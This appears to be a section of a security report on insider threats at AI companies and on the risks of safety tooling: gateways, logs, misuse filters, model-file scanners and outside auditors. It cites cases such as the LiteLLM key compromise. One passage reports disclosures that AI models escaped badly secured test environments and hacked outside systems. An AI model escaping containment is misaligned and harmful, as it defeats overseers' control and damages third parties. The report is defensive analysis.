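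Google's defences may have been weaker than the sentence for the crime suggests. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still spent almost a year moving documents out of one of the world's most capable technology companies. A more disciplined thief could presumably have taken at least as much.

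### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. OpenAI used its own models to identify the device and where it had come from, then told the FBI that an employee had planted it. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer on the product team, on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still open.

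ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Existing cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to enter it. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says that camera filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he left a bag containing his wallet and a second recording device elsewhere in the building. It doesn't say what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

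Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. They argued against releasing him, citing his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and in October the judge ordered him held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting.

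On November 24 the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes a motion in which the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

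OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversations, which a microphone in an executives' meeting room would capture. Those conversations could reveal unannounced plans as well as training methods.

### Restraining people who have permission

The most direct precaution is to give fewer people access. Suppose 200 people can each copy a model's weights without anyone's help, and each has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal them in a given year (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. If only 20 people have access, it falls to 2%.

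Two-person approval means that nobody can copy the weights until a second person has agreed. A thief then needs an accomplice. In a group of n people, the chance that at least two are willing is

1 − 0.999^n − n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1)

which subtracts the chance that nobody is willing and the chance that exactly one person is.

| People with access | One person can copy the weights | Two people must agree |
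|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Two-person approval therefore protects a group of 200 about as well as cutting the group to 20. Using both measures reduces the chance to about one in 5,000, even if the two willing people always find each other.

These odds depend on everyone checking requests properly. If busy colleagues approve one request in 20 without reading it, a lone thief among the 20 people has a 5% chance of success with a single request. The yearly chance of a theft is then at least 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, five times the figure in the table. A thief who can ask one colleague after another has a higher chance of success, unless a refusal sets off an alert.

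The protection is also weaker than calculated if employees collude, because the calculation treats each person's willingness as independent. A gang or intelligence service that has recruited one employee can use that person to find another. If this works one time in ten, the yearly chance is about 0.2%. The approver should not work for the person making the request. At Trenchant, for example, an approver might have found it hard to refuse the general manager.

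A shared administrator can do even more damage. Suppose five administrators run the approval system, and any of them can change its rules or use somebody else's account to approve requests. Each could steal the weights alone. The chance that at least one is willing is about 0.5%, more than 25 times the risk that two-person approval was supposed to achieve. To avoid this, a second person must also approve changes to the approval system.

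A company can also let people use a model through an interface that has no command for copying it. An insider could still photograph the screen, as the one at CrowdStrike did, but this is impractical for weights. If each picture captured 5,000 bytes, a two-terabyte model would take 400 million pictures, or more than 12 years at one a second. Photographs are a much more practical way to steal a page describing how the company trained the model.

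Insiders can misuse a model even through an interface that prevents them from copying it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that some employees work with "helpful-only" models, versions without the usual safety filters. An employee could use one to plan a cyberattack. An insider could also sabotage safety research or tamper with the training of the next model. Preventing these harms requires some monitoring of what people ask the models to do.

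Monitoring insiders requires logs they cannot edit. The impostor at KnowBe4 altered the history files on his laptop, but the security agent had already sent its alerts to the company's security staff. A log stored only on his laptop, or one he administered, would have been much less useful. Logs mostly help a company catch a thief rather than prevent the theft, so to protect model weights they need to trigger an alert before the transfer finishes. They can also deter people who expect to be caught.

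### How company frameworks treat insiders

Anthropic is unusually explicit that it does not expect to stop sophisticated insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote its February 2026 risk report, in which these insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3", the company's current security standard. Anthropic explained that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. Its promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections does not by itself bring these insiders into scope.

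How much this excludes depends on which insiders count as sophisticated. Delaney and colleagues give the example of an insider working with a foreign intelligence service. If the exclusion covers only such people, it is fairly modest, since nobody has shown how to stop them reliably. Even RAND's SL3, which is meant to cover insiders, was not designed for the strongest states. If the exclusion also covers any engineer with standing access to the weights, it leaves out the people best placed to steal them.

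On paper, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is broader than Anthropic's statement. It calls for safeguards that work against malicious people inside and outside the company and against misaligned models. But, like OpenAI's governance framework, it doesn't specify how capable an attacker the safeguards should stop. Anthropic's statement at least shows that a gap exists.

California's and New York's laws require developers to describe how they manage risks from the internal use of their models, but set no minimum standard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which binds only the companies that sign it, requires protection against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by models. Companies now also treat AI agents that hold credentials as possible insiders.

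Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people can use their most capable internal models, retrain them, or access their weights. Companies would also report their background checks, monitoring, approval rules and past violations. They suggest giving this information to regulators in confidence, because describing the defences publicly could help a thief. This is a sensible compromise, but the public would have to rely on regulators who may lack the staff or expertise to judge the reports.

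A low number of flagged employees needs to be interpreted carefully, because a company that watches its staff less closely will flag fewer of them. Delaney and colleagues count a low number in favour of a company that also has thorough vetting and strong deterrents. The number of people with access to the weights is a better measure because a regulator can check it against the company's systems.

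### What insider controls cost

If 200 researchers each make one request a day for a copy of the weights, and a colleague spends ten minutes checking each request, the checks take 33 hours a day, the work of about four full-time employees. People under that pressure will start approving requests without reading them. If a good interface lets researchers do 95% of this work without asking for a copy, the remaining checks take less than two hours a day.

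The larger harm is probably lost research. Researchers who cannot open a model's weights may be unable to run unusual experiments, including some that would make the model safer. Nobody has published a good measurement of this loss. OpenAI's complaint about delays after it restricted its research clusters in the summer of 2026 suggests that the loss can be large, although those restrictions mainly limited what models could do, rather than what people could do.

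Insider controls can also lead companies to suspect employees because of where they come from. Foreign governments do sometimes pressure their citizens abroad, but nationality is a poor way to find thieves. Williams was an Australian who had worked for an allied intelligence agency, and he sold to Russia. The impostor at KnowBe4 appeared to be American. In Ding's case, a judge found that prosecutors had not proved the link to the Chinese government that made his theft look like espionage.

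Watching only employees from one country can miss most thieves even if that group really is riskier. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees come from a country that worries it, and that 0.5% of them would steal, compared with 0.1% of everyone else (both percentages are invented). On average, the company has 0.5 thieves from that country and 0.9 from elsewhere. Watching only the 100 would miss almost two-thirds of the thieves and treat 199 innocent people as suspects for every guilty one. It might also drive away researchers the company badly needs. Two-person approval applies to everyone, so the company doesn't have to guess who is dishonest.

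Monitoring makes whistleblowers harder to protect, because the logs that can expose a thief can also expose an employee collecting evidence of a safety problem. Employees who know the company records every document they open may decide not to look for such evidence. Legal protection helps only partly if the company can identify a whistleblower first and find another reason to dismiss them.

How much these controls hinder whistleblowers depends on what they protect. Whistleblowers need documents, messages or their own testimony, but hardly ever the weights themselves, so a company can restrict the copying of weights very tightly without making it much harder to report wrongdoing. Protecting training methods hinders whistleblowers more, because it means controlling the documents and conversations they would rely on. Delaney and colleagues recommend confidential channels for employees who think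 somebody is trying to manipulate or coerce them. Employees who want to report the company itself need a channel that its managers and security team cannot read.

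## Monitoring, testing and filtering tools as a way into an AI company

Safety tooling is the software an AI company uses to test, monitor, filter or study its models. To catch a dishonest employee, an abusive customer or a misbehaving model, the company has to record what they do, and the recording software needs access to the systems they use. Someone who takes over one of these tools gets its access, just as the attackers who tampered with Trivy got credentials from the pipelines that ran it.

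### What each kind of tool can reach

A gateway such as LiteLLM passes requests from a company's programs to AI models, and can apply filters or spending limits. Conversation logs let staff check why a model gave a customer bad advice. A misuse filter blocks forbidden requests, such as a question about making a nerve agent. Staff try out a model's abilities in a test environment, which is a closed-off set of machines. For example, they may ask the model to break into a mock company network. They also keep collections of harmful prompts to check that new models refuse them.

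Scanners look for malicious code in model files that staff download. To study how a model reaches an answer, researchers use software that reads its internal states, which are the numbers it calculates along the way.

The table describes typical arrangements, which a careful company can restrict.

| Tool | What it can reach | What it stores | What an outside attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
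| Gateway | Every request and answer it passes on | Keys to AI providers, spending records | Private conversations, free use of paid models |
| Conversation logs | Requests, answers and data that AI agents fetch | Copies of all of these, often for months | Business secrets, personal data, credentials people pasted in |
| Misuse filter | Requests and answers before delivery | Blocking rules, flagged conversations | Knowledge of what gets through, perhaps an off switch |
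| Test environment | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Test tasks and results | Use of an unreleased model, a foothold in research systems |
| Harmful prompts | Nothing by itself | Prompts that have defeated safeguards, sometimes with the answers | Ready-made ways to misuse models |
| Model-file scanner | Files that staff are about to load | Detection rules, results | A way to get malicious files approved |
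| Internal-state reader | Machines with the weights in memory | Recorded internal states, sometimes a copy of the weights | A possible route to the weights |

The four properties that make security products attractive to attackers (privilege, reach, trust and knowledge) vary widely among these tools. Tools that read a model's internal state have the most dangerous privileges, because they usually run where the weights are unencrypted. A collection of harmful prompts has no privileges, but it contains a lot of knowledge an attacker could use. The rules of a misuse filter do too, because they show what the filter would miss.

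Trust in these tools can help an attacker in two ways. Staff may load a file because a scanner has passed it. A logging tool sends out large amounts of data every day, so a security team may not notice if some of that data isn't logs. An egress limit high enough for the logs also allows a thief who controls the logging tool to send out stolen data.

How many companies an attacker can reach through a tool depends mostly on whether the tool was bought or built in-house. LangSmith, a logging platform, processes nearly a billion events a day for its customers, according to Miggo, a security company. A tool built in-house serves only one company, so attackers gain less by compromising it, but fewer outsiders will look for its flaws and report them.

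Frontier developers rarely say which tools they use, and they probably build many of their own. Most of the published flaws are in products sold or given away to other companies that use AI models. These flaws are good evidence of how such tools fail, but they are not evidence that a particular frontier developer was exposed.

### The LiteLLM key that nobody cancelled

Attackers tampered with LiteLLM in March 2026 through the Trivy scanner. A second attack, in October, began with a mistake by LiteLLM. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the company accidentally published a file on May 27 that contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed and removed the file, and they put the key on a list for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

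An unidentified attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days later. The agent system held a GitHub token so its agents could propose code changes. That token belonged to the account that owned all the company's repositories, and LiteLLM had not limited the token's permissions. The attacker used the token to take over the repositories and steal the tokens of two engineers, then searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI providers.

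On October 21 the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's. Two-person approval defends well against one dishonest employee, but it fails against an outsider who has stolen both people's credentials.

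The normal office-device rule might not have helped either. When the attacker could not get approval for a change to the release system, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Wang acknowledged that the same token could also have removed the office-device rule.

LiteLLM learned of the malicious version about an hour and a quarter after its release. A researcher at another company had reported it almost an hour earlier, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). In March, customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker package were safe, but this time the attacker controlled the release process and the Docker package was malicious too.

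Martin cited an estimate from the security company Wiz that users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen cloud credentials. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

LiteLLM had already decided to cancel the key, so leaving it active was a clear failure of security hygiene. The agent system was a forgotten experiment and not part of LiteLLM's product, but it was dangerous because it held the most powerful credential in the company.

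### Flaws in gateways, logs and filters

Some LiteLLM users had left their gateways open. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported that 9.6% of 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no key. Anyone who found one of these servers could act as its administrator, and could then take full control of the machine through a feature for adding custom filters, which are meant to block harmful requests.

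LiteLLM has fixed both the flaw in the filter feature and a related login flaw that Wiz saw attackers exploiting. Customers still have to choose their own key. The 9.6% covers only servers that outsiders could reach, and a careful company would keep its gateway off the public internet, so the figure probably overstates the problem at frontier developers.

Logging platforms can expose the data that AI agents fetch while they work, such as customer records or source code, as well as conversations. LangSmith, a logging platform made by LangChain, records this data. Miggo found a flaw that could let an attacker take over a LangSmith user's account if the user visited a malicious web page. LangChain fixed its hosted service about two weeks after Miggo's report in December 2025, and later said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Customers who ran their own copy had to install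 an update.

LangSmith also had a less dramatic flaw that may be harder for customers to guard against. Its software for programmers includes a setting to keep a model's answers out of the logs. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41182* explains that the setting did not work when the model sent its answer a piece at a time, as chatbots usually do, so the logs kept the full text. Customers who had turned the setting on had little reason to check whether it worked. Newer versions fix the flaw.

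Langfuse, another logging platform, stores customers' keys to AI providers. A flaw let project members with few privileges obtain those keys, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41487*, an entry in the American government's database of software flaws. Only project members could exploit it, so the main danger came from insiders and outsiders who had stolen a member's password. Langfuse has since released a fix.

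Attackers have also tampered with a filtering product. On May 11, 2026, someone published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, a free library that programmers use to check a model's inputs and outputs. The security company Gurucul reported that the project's maintainers traced the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub token. Researchers noticed the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI blocked the package.

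The maintainers found no evidence that the malicious version had sent users' data through their systems, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*. This is weak reassurance, because a thief would normally send stolen data somewhere else. The maintainers advised anyone who had installed the version to replace every credential on the machine.

Test environments can also fail by letting models out. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI in July that models had reached outside systems because test environments were badly configured or inadequately secured.

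### Scanners that approve malicious models

Many AI model files use a format called pickle, which can include program code that runs as soon as somebody opens the file. Hugging Face and other public model libraries therefore scan uploaded models. A researcher who opens a malicious downloaded model on a work computer may give the attacker access to everything that computer can reach, which at an AI company could include the weights of its own models.

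JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three critical flaws in PickleScan, the most widely used of these scanners, each of which could let a malicious file through. JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and PickleScan's developers fixed them about nine weeks later. JFrog called the widespread reliance on PickleScan a single point of failure, since one flaw weakens the defences of everyone who depends on it. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but the developers' fixes confirm that the flaws were real.

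Other researchers found more ways past the scanners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PickleScan, as Hugging Face used it, missed every one of the study's malicious test files. JFrog's scanner, which Hugging Face also uses, caught at least one of them. Hugging Face displays the most serious warning from any of its scanners, so users may still be warned about a file that one scanner misses.

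Using many scanners is still not enough against a well-designed attack. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested new attacks on ten scanners and four model libraries. The best attack got past the scanners 63% of the time. One malicious example file passed every scanner they tried on it. Their suggested improvements made two existing defences more accurate but did not solve the underlying problem.

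Most scanners check files against a list of forbidden operations, so an attacker needs to find only one that isn't on the list. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this with harmless stand-ins for malicious files. It also notes that a scanner that runs a file to observe its behaviour may detect malicious code only after that code has run. This is acceptable on an isolated machine but not on a researcher's laptop.

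A poor scanner can increase the risk if it makes people less careful. Suppose staff would open 100 unfamiliar models a year without a scanner, but 200 with one, because they trust its results. If the scanner misses a particular attack 63% of the time, opening 200 scanned models is as dangerous as opening 126 unscanned ones.

The best remedy is to rely less on the scanner. JFrog recommends formats such as Safetensors, which store a model's numbers but cannot run code. A company can open older files on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and convert them there. JFrog doubts that companies should permit only a short list of approved operations, because developers under pressure may switch off a control that blocks too much of their work.

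### Letting outside evaluators and auditors in

More outsiders will soon need access to AI companies' systems. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment follows a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, reported in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits that Illinois requires will follow in 2028.

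Evaluators have good reasons to want deep access. If they can use only the public version of a model, they cannot tell how dangerous it would be without its filters. They also cannot find a forgotten copy of the weights, or confirm from the logs that nobody took one, just by reading the company's security policies.

But each evaluator is also another supplier with credentials, and its reports list weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed, much like the flaw reports stolen from F5. If several AI companies share an evaluator, an attacker has more to gain from breaking into it. Suppose six companies each hire a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes its client. On average, 0.12 companies are exposed each year. If all six share one evaluator with the same 2% chance, the average is still 0.12, but one break-in exposes all six. If sharing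 attracts enough additional attackers to double the chance to 4%, the average rises to 0.24.

A specialist with six large clients might be able to afford better security than six small firms, but outsiders need some way to check this. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, has asked who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her question is reasonable, even though her firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules for auditors.

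Much of the conflict goes away if evaluators get only the access their task requires. An auditor checking who can copy the weights needs the list of accounts and the access records, but not the weights. An evaluator testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs the model without its filters, but can use it through an interface with no command for copying it. Only research on the model's internals requires access close to the weights.

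For this most sensitive work, evaluators can work at the company, on its machines and under supervision. They leave their own laptops outside, and staff check what they take away. This makes it hard to steal a model, but the company can watch what the evaluators examine and could object to findings it dislikes. To protect the evaluators' independence, the two sides can agree in advance that the company may remove only specified kinds of secrets from a report, and that any removals will be disclosed in it.

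A secure enclave uses confidential computing in place of the human supervisor. The company's model and the evaluator's tests run together inside the enclave, where the company can't see the tests and the evaluator can't see the model. Only the agreed results come out. Keeping the tests secret also stops the company from using them to prepare its model. However, an enclave suits planned tests better than open-ended exploration. The company also has physical access to the chips, so evaluators would have to either trust it not to use an attack such as TEE.fail or inspect the machines themselves.

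The company can also run the tests itself and hand over the results without the raw data. This exposes the least, but gives the evaluator the weakest evidence. The evaluator can strengthen it by inspecting a random sample of the test records in full. If the company has falsified 5% of 1,000 records, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified record. The evaluator would have to choose the sample after the company has finalized the results, so that the company cannot falsify only the records that won't be inspected.

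The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as the fourth priority in AI security and protocols for auditing AI companies as the seventh. Three of the writers work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

### When is a tool worth adding?

A safety tool is worth adding if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected loss from its own compromise. The expected loss it prevents is the reduction in the chance of a loss multiplied by the size of that loss. The expected loss from compromise is the chance that someone uses the tool against its owner multiplied by the damage they could do with it.

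Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of losing 100 units, and a monitoring tool would cut that chance to 6%. The tool prevents an expected loss of (10% − 6%) × 100 = 4 units. If there is also a 1% chance that an attacker uses the tool to cause the same loss, it adds an expected loss of 1 unit. The company's net gain is 3 units, minus the cost of buying and running the tool.

The company then considers a second tool that does much the same job. The second tool prevents only another 0.5, because the first already catches most of what it would find. It has the same 1% chance of compromise, so on balance it makes the company worse off.

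| Tool | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss added | Net gain | Worth adding if the chance of compromise is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4% |
| Second, overlapping tool | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5% |

All these figures are invented, and no company knows the real ones accurately. This uncertainty matters less for the first tool, which is worthwhile even if the real chance of compromise is three times the estimate. The second is worthwhile only if the real chance is half the estimate or less. A company should therefore ask what a new tool would catch that its existing tools miss. Vendors are more likely to advertise how much the tool catches by itself.

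The calculation should also include losses to people outside the company. A misuse filter may prevent a crime whose victims have no connection with the company, and a stolen log may hurt customers more than it hurts the company. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore buy too few filters and keep its logs too long.

### Would a company be safer without safety tools?

An AI company can be better off with a flawed safety tool than with none, though the flaws are a reason to look after the tool. In the example, the company's expected loss is 10 without any tool. With the first tool it is 7, of which 6 comes from the original danger and 1 from the tool.

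The public record can make these tools look worse than they are, because researchers publish the flaws they find, but few people publish the attacks that a filter blocked. The benefits can be large. Security software on a laptop exposed an impostor at KnowBe4, and an automatic alert led Cloudflare to end a break-in.

Going without a tool may also leave much of the danger in place. If a company removes its gateway, it still needs keys to AI providers and has to put one in every program that uses a model. Keeping no logs leaves fewer secrets to steal, but after a break-in the company may be unable to find out what the intruder reached.

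The objection applies much more strongly to keeping tools that nobody needs any more. An abandoned tool prevents no loss, but its credentials may still work and its owners are less likely to install updates. LiteLLM could have avoided the October attack by shutting down its agent system after the experiment, even if it had never cancelled the exposed key.

### Reducing what a compromised tool can do

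A company can also make a tool worthwhile by limiting the damage an attacker could do with it. If restrictions cut that damage from 100 to 20, the second tool in the example becomes worth adding, because it prevents an expected loss of 0.5 and adds only 0.2.

An attacker who takes over a monitoring tool with read-only access cannot use it to switch off a filter or tamper with a model, but can still copy any weights the tool can read. A tool that studies a model's internal states should therefore run inside the protected network and send out only its findings. Misuse filters cannot be read-only because they have to block requests, but they don't need permission to do anything else.

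Separate credentials keep an attacker who takes over one tool from reaching the rest. LiteLLM's agents needed only to propose code changes. If the company had given them a service account with that permission alone, the attacker could have proposed malicious changes, but somebody else would have had to approve them.

It also helps to give a tool less data. Mixpanel only measured how people used one of OpenAI's websites, so its breach exposed no conversations, passwords or keys. Miggo recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches a logging platform. The LangSmith flaw shows that companies need to test whether this removal works, for example by sending a made-up secret through the system and searching the logs for it.

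Short retention means deleting records soon after the company has used them. If a company keeps conversations for 30 days instead of a year, a quick theft exposes about 8% as many conversations. The reduction is smaller if the intruder stays. Over 90 days, an intruder could copy 120 days of conversations under the 30-day limit, which is 26% of the 455 days they could copy under the one-year limit.

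Intruders sometimes stay that long. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique link or credential, so anyone who used one must have read that prompt. Dragos found that intruders had been copying prompts at three companies that host AI models, starting as early as mid-July, and that none of the three had noticed.

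Some of the stolen prompts were marked never to be stored by the host. In the largest of the breaches, the intruder copied requests as they arrived, so deleting them afterwards would not have protected them. HD Moore, who leads research at Dragos, wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An AI company could plant fake credentials in its own logs and watch for anyone who tries them.

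Deleting records early can also destroy evidence. Spies who install malware on network devices often go unnoticed for more than a year, and by then a company that deletes records after 30 days would have no record of how they got in. Investigators mostly need to know who logged in, from where, and what they opened. They rarely need the text of customers' conversations, so a company can delete the conversations after a few weeks and keep the access records for several years, on a separate system that the monitoring tools can add to but not edit.
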